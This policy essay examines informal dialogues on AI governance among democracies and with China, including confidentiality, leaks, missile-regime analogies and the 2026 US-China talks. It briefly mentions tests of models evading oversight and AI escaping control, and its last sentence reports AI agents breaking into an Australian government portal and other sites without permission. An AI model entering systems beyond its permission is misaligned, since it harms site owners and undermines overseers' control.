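The Chatham House Rule shields speakers and also keeps good ideas from becoming controversial because of who first suggested them. According to Guest and colleagues, Pugwash's organisers considered this kind of confidentiality essential. Guest and colleagues favour it for unofficial talks on AI safety, but warn that it "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways" and could do more harm than good in meetings between governments.

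Track 1.5 dialogues fall between these cases because officials attend. An Australian senator can ask a minister why the government signed an agreement and request the papers. But if an argument made at a closed dialogue leads an official to change their advice to the minister, the senator cannot find out who made the argument or whom that person worked for.

The Rule also spreads information unevenly, because participants may use what they hear. The Microsoft vice-president who spoke in Sydney could learn what officials were thinking about regulation, while uninvited smaller competitors and the taxpayers who helped pay for the event had to wait for the summary.

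Discussions can be frank without being secret. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought this kept the conference from looking like a secretive meeting whose conclusions everybody else had to accept. The US National Institutes of Health adopted the conference's recommendations. But the biologists were discussing their own experiments, and few of them had to worry about contradicting a minister. Guest and colleagues suspect that for most dialogues on AI, the advantages of confidentiality outweigh those of openness.

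The FCAI takes a middle course by publishing its briefing guides and anonymous summaries. This preserves most of the speakers' protection while letting outsiders at least check what the organisers asked participants to read.

### Leaking what others should not know

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses two ways a conversation about AI safety can reveal too much. One is "proliferation", the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with more offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. Some safety techniques make a model more useful as well as safer. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, makes it easier to steer, which also helps a government that wants to use it as a weapon.

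The other is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which participants reveal how advanced a country's AI is against its government's wishes. This can happen by accident. If an engineer mentions that her company has begun testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, listeners may infer, rightly or wrongly, that the newest one can. A rival that learns of a weakness can exploit it, and one that learns it has overestimated the other side may act more boldly.

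Guest and Williams wrote mainly about talks between Americans and Chinese, but they expect much of their analysis to apply to other groups. Allies have less to fear from one another's armies, but their companies still compete, and a developer may not want its staff to reveal internal results to a rival firm in the same dialogue. A government may also decline to share with its allies, as the American export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026.

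Their basic test is whether people can discuss a subject without revealing non-public technical details or capabilities of anyone's systems. They list topics that mostly pass and warn about related ones that may not.

| Theme | Safer to discuss | Riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and safety frameworks | Which dangerous ability a company has just begun testing for |
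| National rules | Lessons from regulation, such as whether to have one regulator or several | Which risks are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| International rules | New institutions; "red lines" for AI | Private evidence about which dangers will come next |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous AI | What researchers should publish; joint efforts by governments | How companies protect their models from theft |
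| Safety risks | Published research on accidents and misuse | Problems seen only in unreleased systems |
| Safety methods | Keeping systems safe when they interact; discouraging them from seeking power; detecting unusual behaviour | Methods that also make models more capable |
| Testing models | Access for auditors; tests of whether a model can evade human oversight | Tests of offensive abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons |

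The distinction in the last row arises because evaluators often test a model for a dangerous ability by trying to bring it out, through careful prompting or further training. Sharing a good test for knowledge of biological weapons may therefore teach a rival how to obtain that knowledge from its own model. A rival has less to gain from a model that escapes its operators, though Guest and Williams warn that work on tests of evasion might help developers build more capable AI agents.

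Guest and Williams repeatedly acknowledge that following the list can exclude the most useful contributions, which often concern unpublished information. A dialogue limited to published research can still correct misunderstandings, but participants could read that research without meeting.

It is also unclear whether leaks make an AI race worse. In one formal model that Guest and Williams cite, more disclosure increases the danger. In a later one, this happens only when a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Disclosure might calm a race if each side had been overestimating the other. Guest and Williams suggest debriefing participants afterwards to catch mistaken impressions. They do not discuss espionage against participants, which a list of topics cannot prevent.

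### Agreement among similar people

Dialogues can also mislead their own participants. Guest and Williams recommend several company practices, citing strong agreement among experts. They add that the 2023 survey they rely on seems to have included only experts from Western institutions, so Chinese experts may know of good practices that it missed.

The trilateral group's first meetings have a similar weakness. Warren and colleagues reported a "strong appetite" in Washington for cooperation on AI. They thank members of eight American institutions, including Brookings, which co-runs the FCAI, and the Center for a New American Security, where Rasser wrote his paper for the Quad Tech Network. When the same institutions contribute to several dialogues, similar advice from each is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent groups.

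If the views of *n* people have an average correlation *r*, perhaps because they read the same reports and used to work in the same offices, a formula from survey statistics treats them as roughly equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent opinions. The Sydney dialogue had 60 participants. To take two illustrative values, a correlation of 0.2 would make them equivalent to fewer than five independent people, and a correlation of 0.05 to about 15. Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the organisers did not favour one side when they sent the invitations.

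Even genuine agreement among experts is different from agreement between states. Many participants in Washington noted that free movement for AI researchers would need leadership from the top in all three countries. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make clear how little influence some participants have over their own institutions, because trust suffers when an institution later acts against what its representative said. They also recommend inviting people with opposing views of the other countries, which among allies would mean including someone who thinks the alliance is a mistake.

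### Letting more people in

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give the public a regular part in international AI governance. Its white paper came out on 6 July 2026, the day the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Under the plan, as Davies (2026) summarises it in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, local groups would hold "community assemblies" where residents learn about AI and discuss what they want from it. Official forums would create "docking points", where leaders would have to make room for the results and engage with them.

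Davies cites experience from climate policy and argues that the evidence clearly shows the public can contribute to highly technical global discussions. He is an advocate, and the link to official AI talks is still largely a plan. In September 2026 the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies. It focuses more on the UN and the AI summit due in Geneva in 2027, which are already fairly public, than on closed meetings of allies.

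Ebner and colleagues make a case for inclusive informal diplomacy that applies more directly to such meetings. They want civil society groups and researchers to have more say, and warn that AI governance in Latin America could become "elite-driven". The reforms they take from earlier work include open selection of participants, money for groups that could not otherwise attend, and a "duty to respond", which would oblige organisers to answer contributions. When they asked their 17 survey respondents how to improve trust, public transparency requirements were the most popular answer.

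In Ebner and colleagues' study, two-thirds of the Latin American respondents, apparently six out of nine, rated the effectiveness of informal diplomacy at three or lower on a scale of one to five. One interviewee was more positive, and said such dialogues had helped to correct details in regulation. Inclusion also takes time and money, and the researchers themselves had trouble recruiting women and African experts, some of whom cancelled at the last minute.

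The main objection is that wider and more public meetings lose the candour that makes unofficial dialogue useful. The UN's July meeting drew more than 4,200 participants and representatives of over 170 countries, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). No official would try out a half-formed idea in front of them. This is a strong objection to opening the meetings, but a weaker one to most of the other proposals. Organisers can name their funders, advertise some of the seats and publish disagreements without revealing who said what. They could also send a question to a few community assemblies before a meeting, discuss the answers in private and publish a reply. That would take some time, but participants would learn whether people outside their own circle agree with them.

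## Does agreement among democracies help or hinder arms control with rivals?

China does not take part in the Forum for Cooperation on AI, the Quad or the Trilateral Security Dialogue, although many of the dangers discussed at their unofficial meetings involve Chinese AI. Some writers approve of this because they want democracies to decide among themselves what they need and become strong enough to insist on it. Others think a limit on military AI is of little use unless the governments most likely to break it have helped to write it. A compromise is to begin with a few friendly countries and let others join later, as seven democracies did with missile exports in 1987. In 2026, the United States and China resumed official talks on AI without the allies.

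### Building the coalition first

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, want the United States and its partners to build a joint institution that would study what hostile states or criminals could do with the most advanced models and what a model might do if it escaped control, and develop countermeasures. It would build on the British and American AI safety institutes, which had already tested leading companies' models together. Other governments could join only if they were "ready, willing, and able". Even Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States and Britain, would not be admitted automatically.

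Advocates of starting with cooperation among democracies give several reasons for not beginning with arms control. Companies control the technology, and governments have not worked out their relations with those companies. Universal agreements on biological and chemical weapons have a discouraging record. Arms control with Moscow worked only once each side understood the other's strategic needs and both saw a practical way to verify compliance. That took 18 years, until the test ban of 1963, and by then the worst of the confrontation had passed. On this view, allies who study the threat together are doing preparatory work that any later negotiation would need.

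Allied unity has sometimes helped arms control more directly. In December 1979 NATO decided both to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe and to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983, but they came back, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished the whole class. If West Germany and Italy had refused the missiles, Washington would have had much less to trade. But NATO had also agreed on what to offer Moscow, whereas the allied dialogues on defence AI have mostly recommended building capability, and none of them has proposed what to offer China in return for restraint.

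Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a harder version of the argument, which rules out offering China a deal. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, they write, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. As precedents, they cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They add that China trails in the best models and in hardware, so it gains from anything that slows the leaders. They also consider verification almost impossible, since the same model serves civilian and military purposes.

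The record of past treaties suggests that governments should expect some cheating and sign only agreements they can check. The Soviet Union built most of its biological arsenal after joining a convention that had no inspections, whereas under the 1987 missile treaty inspectors watched the two sides destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. Russia later violated that treaty too, but American intelligence noticed, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Because cheating alone does not settle the matter, Dodge and Hochberg's case depends mostly on verification, where Fujimoto and Benz, who are friendlier to arms control, also find a serious gap. Dodge and Hochberg say that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing the verification argument, from ideas that came out of a conversation between the model and one of them.

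Dodge and Hochberg's remedy, like the treaties they criticize, would be hard to enforce. They want Washington to deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent, acting alone and pressing its allies to follow. But to show that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, they describe how poorly the United States enforces its existing chip controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the West will lose about half its advantage in key inputs in five to ten years. If so, the next few years may be the best time to trade some of that advantage for limits. They would answer that China will break any agreement it signs.

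The coalition that Zelikow and colleagues propose could make arms control harder, even if it were purely defensive and every member meant well. It would need models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm", since nobody can prepare for an attack without knowing what it would look like. Outsiders would see a closed alliance secretly building dangerous AI, and Chinese officials could easily misread its purpose, as Soviet officials misread Fort Detrick.

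### Bringing rivals into the room

Some limits are useless unless rivals also accept them. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates issued the Rome Declaration, which calls for a treaty on AI in nuclear command. China, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia are among the nine states with nuclear weapons, so a treaty among democracies would not cover software that could misread a warning in Moscow or Beijing. The democracies could sign one quickly because the United States, Britain and France have already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but it would change little for the same reason.

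Scientists have been more willing than governments to write such limits together. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of computing's Turing Award, proposed red lines for AI. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for independent research on verification. Their red lines would constrain leading developers in both countries. The participants sign their statements, so readers know who agreed. But most already worried about the dangers, and none could bind a government or a company.

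The Europe-China dialogue dealt more directly with armed forces. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the Chinese host of the dialogue with Brookings, held four meetings in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. Participants came from think tanks, companies, universities and international organisations. According to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they first sorted the risks and then worked through hypothetical cases.

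In one case, an AI system advising a navy misidentifies a civilian ship. Participants traced the error to poor training data and to operators who trust a machine's recommendation too readily. They also found that agencies and countries had no standard way to contact one another after such an incident, so a mistake at sea could grow into a crisis. The other case concerned AI-enabled weapons in a land war, and participants discussed who should answer for unintended harm: the system's designers, its operators or their commanders.

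Participants used these cases to develop confidence-building measures in stages. Governments would start with technical faults such as bias and unreliability, which neither side has much reason to defend, and learn how the other side's methods work. They would also quickly share information about incidents and serious vulnerabilities. Participants wanted militaries to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical moments to leave time for human judgment, though they recognised that an emergency may not allow it.

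Experts from rival systems could agree on this much because none of it requires anyone to give up a weapon. The published summary does not specify a notification procedure, a deadline or a type of weapon to exclude. It mentions differences in priorities between Chinese and European participants but does not describe them, though they would probably have been more informative than the agreement.

The organisers recommend inviting defence and foreign-policy officials as observers, which would turn the series into track 1.5. CISS already does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, so its experts can probably reach officials, while the European participants would have to reach many governments separately. An allied dialogue beforehand could help the Europeans work out which notification rules their own forces could accept. But it would hinder them if they arrived with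 a finished text. China has stayed out of the Political Declaration on military AI, perhaps partly because the United States wrote the first version.

### Starting with seven: the missile regime

Zelikow and colleagues would keep China out of their small defensive core but welcome it into a wider group of countries that supply advanced computing, if it sets up an AI safety institute. They also want broad scientific exchange that includes China. They mention, without taking a position, a possible bargain modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme, under which leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe systems with states that accept safeguards at home. Dodge and Hochberg see that programme as a warning, because some of the technology and trained people it spread ended up in weapons programmes.

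The Missile Technology Control Regime is a closer test of starting small. Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany announced it in April 1987, after several years of confidential talks. It is an understanding rather than a treaty. Each member applies common guidelines through its own export laws, and no inspectors check compliance. The central rule covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and the reach needed in a regional war. Members agreed to refuse nearly all such exports, and never to export the factories that make them. Because a rocket flies farther with a lighter load, officials judge the range and payload a system could achieve, not just those the seller advertises.

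The regime now has 35 members. The history of those who joined and those who did not is uneven.

| Country | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Joined 1993 | Gave up its Condor II missile |
| Russia | Joined 1995 | First agreed not to sell India the technology for a rocket engine |
| South Africa | Joined 1995 | Ended its own large-rocket programme |
| Brazil | Joined 1995 | Kept its space-launch programme |
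| South Korea | Joined 2001 | First settled new limits on its missiles with Washington |
| India | Joined 2016 | Kept its nuclear-capable missiles |
| China | Applied 2004, still outside | Had promised in the early 1990s to follow the guidelines; members doubted its export controls |
| Iran, North Korea, Pakistan | Outside | North Korea sold missiles to the other two |

The Missile Technology Control Regime's best-known success is the end of Condor II, a missile Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq using technology from European companies. The regime's new guidelines made that technology harder to get, and the United States pressed Argentina to stop. The regime deserves only part of the credit, because Argentina's government in the early 1990s also wanted better relations with Washington.

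India's case shows how long the delay can be. Russia had agreed to sell India engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. After American sanctions, Russia supplied engines but withheld the technology. India first flew an engine of its own successfully in 2014, about two decades later. Indian officials objected, with some reason, that such engines are slow to fuel and poorly suited to weapons.

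The Missile Technology Control Regime did not stop North Korea, which had no interest in joining. China sold missiles to Pakistan in the early 1990s, after the regime had begun, and promised to follow its guidelines under pressure from American sanctions. Members later helped to draft the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, which asks countries to announce missile launches in advance and is open to all states. More than 140 have signed up, including Russia, but China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The code brought in many countries that already had little to hide, but not the ones that most worried the regime's founders.

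The clearest problem with comparing AI to the Missile Technology Control Regime is that the regime's members promised only not to sell certain missiles to others. They did not promise to give up their own, and the nuclear powers among them kept building long-range missiles. Russia could join in 1995 because it lost some sales but no weapons. The analogy is therefore fairly good for an agreement to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of publicly available models, which China may want as much as the United States does. It is little help in predicting whether China would accept a limit on its own army's AI because Britain and Japan had accepted one first.

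AI also spreads differently from missiles. Suppose six countries outside the regime can sell a missile, and each independently turns a given buyer away with probability 0.8. The chance that all six refuse is about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). If three of them join and stop selling, the chance that the buyer goes without rises to 51 per cent, and if five join, to 80 per cent, so each new member helps. But one release of a downloadable AI model supplies every buyer permanently. If just one outsider has a 0.2 chance of releasing such a model each year, the chance that it releases none in five years is 33 per cent. Zelikow and colleagues thought in 2024 that the best downloadable model might already be Chinese.

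Chips are more like rocket engines because they have to be manufactured and shipped, so a computing suppliers' group is the most plausible successor to the missile regime. According to Zelikow and colleagues, the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the supply chain outside China. But China is the main target of existing chip controls, and a suppliers' group can hardly restrict sales to a country that helps run it. China would presumably also object to Taiwan's membership, since it does not accept Taiwan as a state.

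The norm that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons has already spread beyond a small group. China accepted it in Lima, two years after the three Western nuclear powers did. Their early agreement may have made the commitment look serious, or it may have made it look merely Western. Either way, China accepted it only after direct negotiation, and Russia has still not made the same commitment jointly with the United States.

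### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The official US-China AI talks of 2024 ended after a single session in Geneva. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched, with the Americans sending technical experts and the Chinese sending political and foreign-policy officials. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks.

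Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the new talks between China and the United States began in September as part of their trade consultations. Later that month, Xi paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents among the results. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups.

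The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trade and finance officials are reasonable hosts for that work, but they would not negotiate limits on weapons.

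The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. That covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement from the meeting. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

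The official Chinese account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both sides to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but does not mention armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He thinks that without a clear list of decisions that humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

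Military talks have also grown, though slowly. Defence officials met in Washington for two days at the start of November to discuss crisis communications, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. The memorandum was still unfinished in early December, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet within days, for the fourth time that year.

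Supporters of the coalition can take some comfort from the US-China talks. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggested in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve the talks. The Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump, so pressure and dialogue can coexist at least briefly. China's commerce ministry was still protesting on 1 December, in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026), that the rules were meant to suppress China's AI. However, Chan describes an American lead, and there is little sign that allied agreement on AI played any part.

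The Shenzhen summit was a mixed result for those who want rivals included in talks. Trump, Xi and President Putin held the first three-way meeting of the leaders of the largest nuclear powers, whose support a treaty on AI in nuclear command would need. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AI was not among the reported subjects of their declaration. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". What the two governments have agreed on AI is closer to the modest early steps that the Europe-China experts proposed, especially the incident channel, although nothing public links the agreement to the proposal.

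The idea of starting with a small group of democracies and widening it looks weakest, because the rivals began by dealing with each other. China may not want to join a Western group anyway. Its foreign ministry regards the UN as the main channel for governing AI and its dialogue with the United States as an addition, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China is also building its own group, and at a conference in Shanghai in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). India, by contrast, could be drawn into the missile control regime partly because no rival regime competed for it.

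Allies could still contribute to the American-Chinese channel. An investor told AFP that the channel's value depends on whether the text defines an "incident" and on who staffs each end. In July, before the channel existed, the Forum for Cooperation on AI discussed how to make incident reports comparable. If Europeans, Japanese and Americans already shared a definition, it would be a useful draft to put to Beijing. The allies also have a stake in these questions, since OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal, among other websites they had no permission to enter, and Australia is not part of the new channel.
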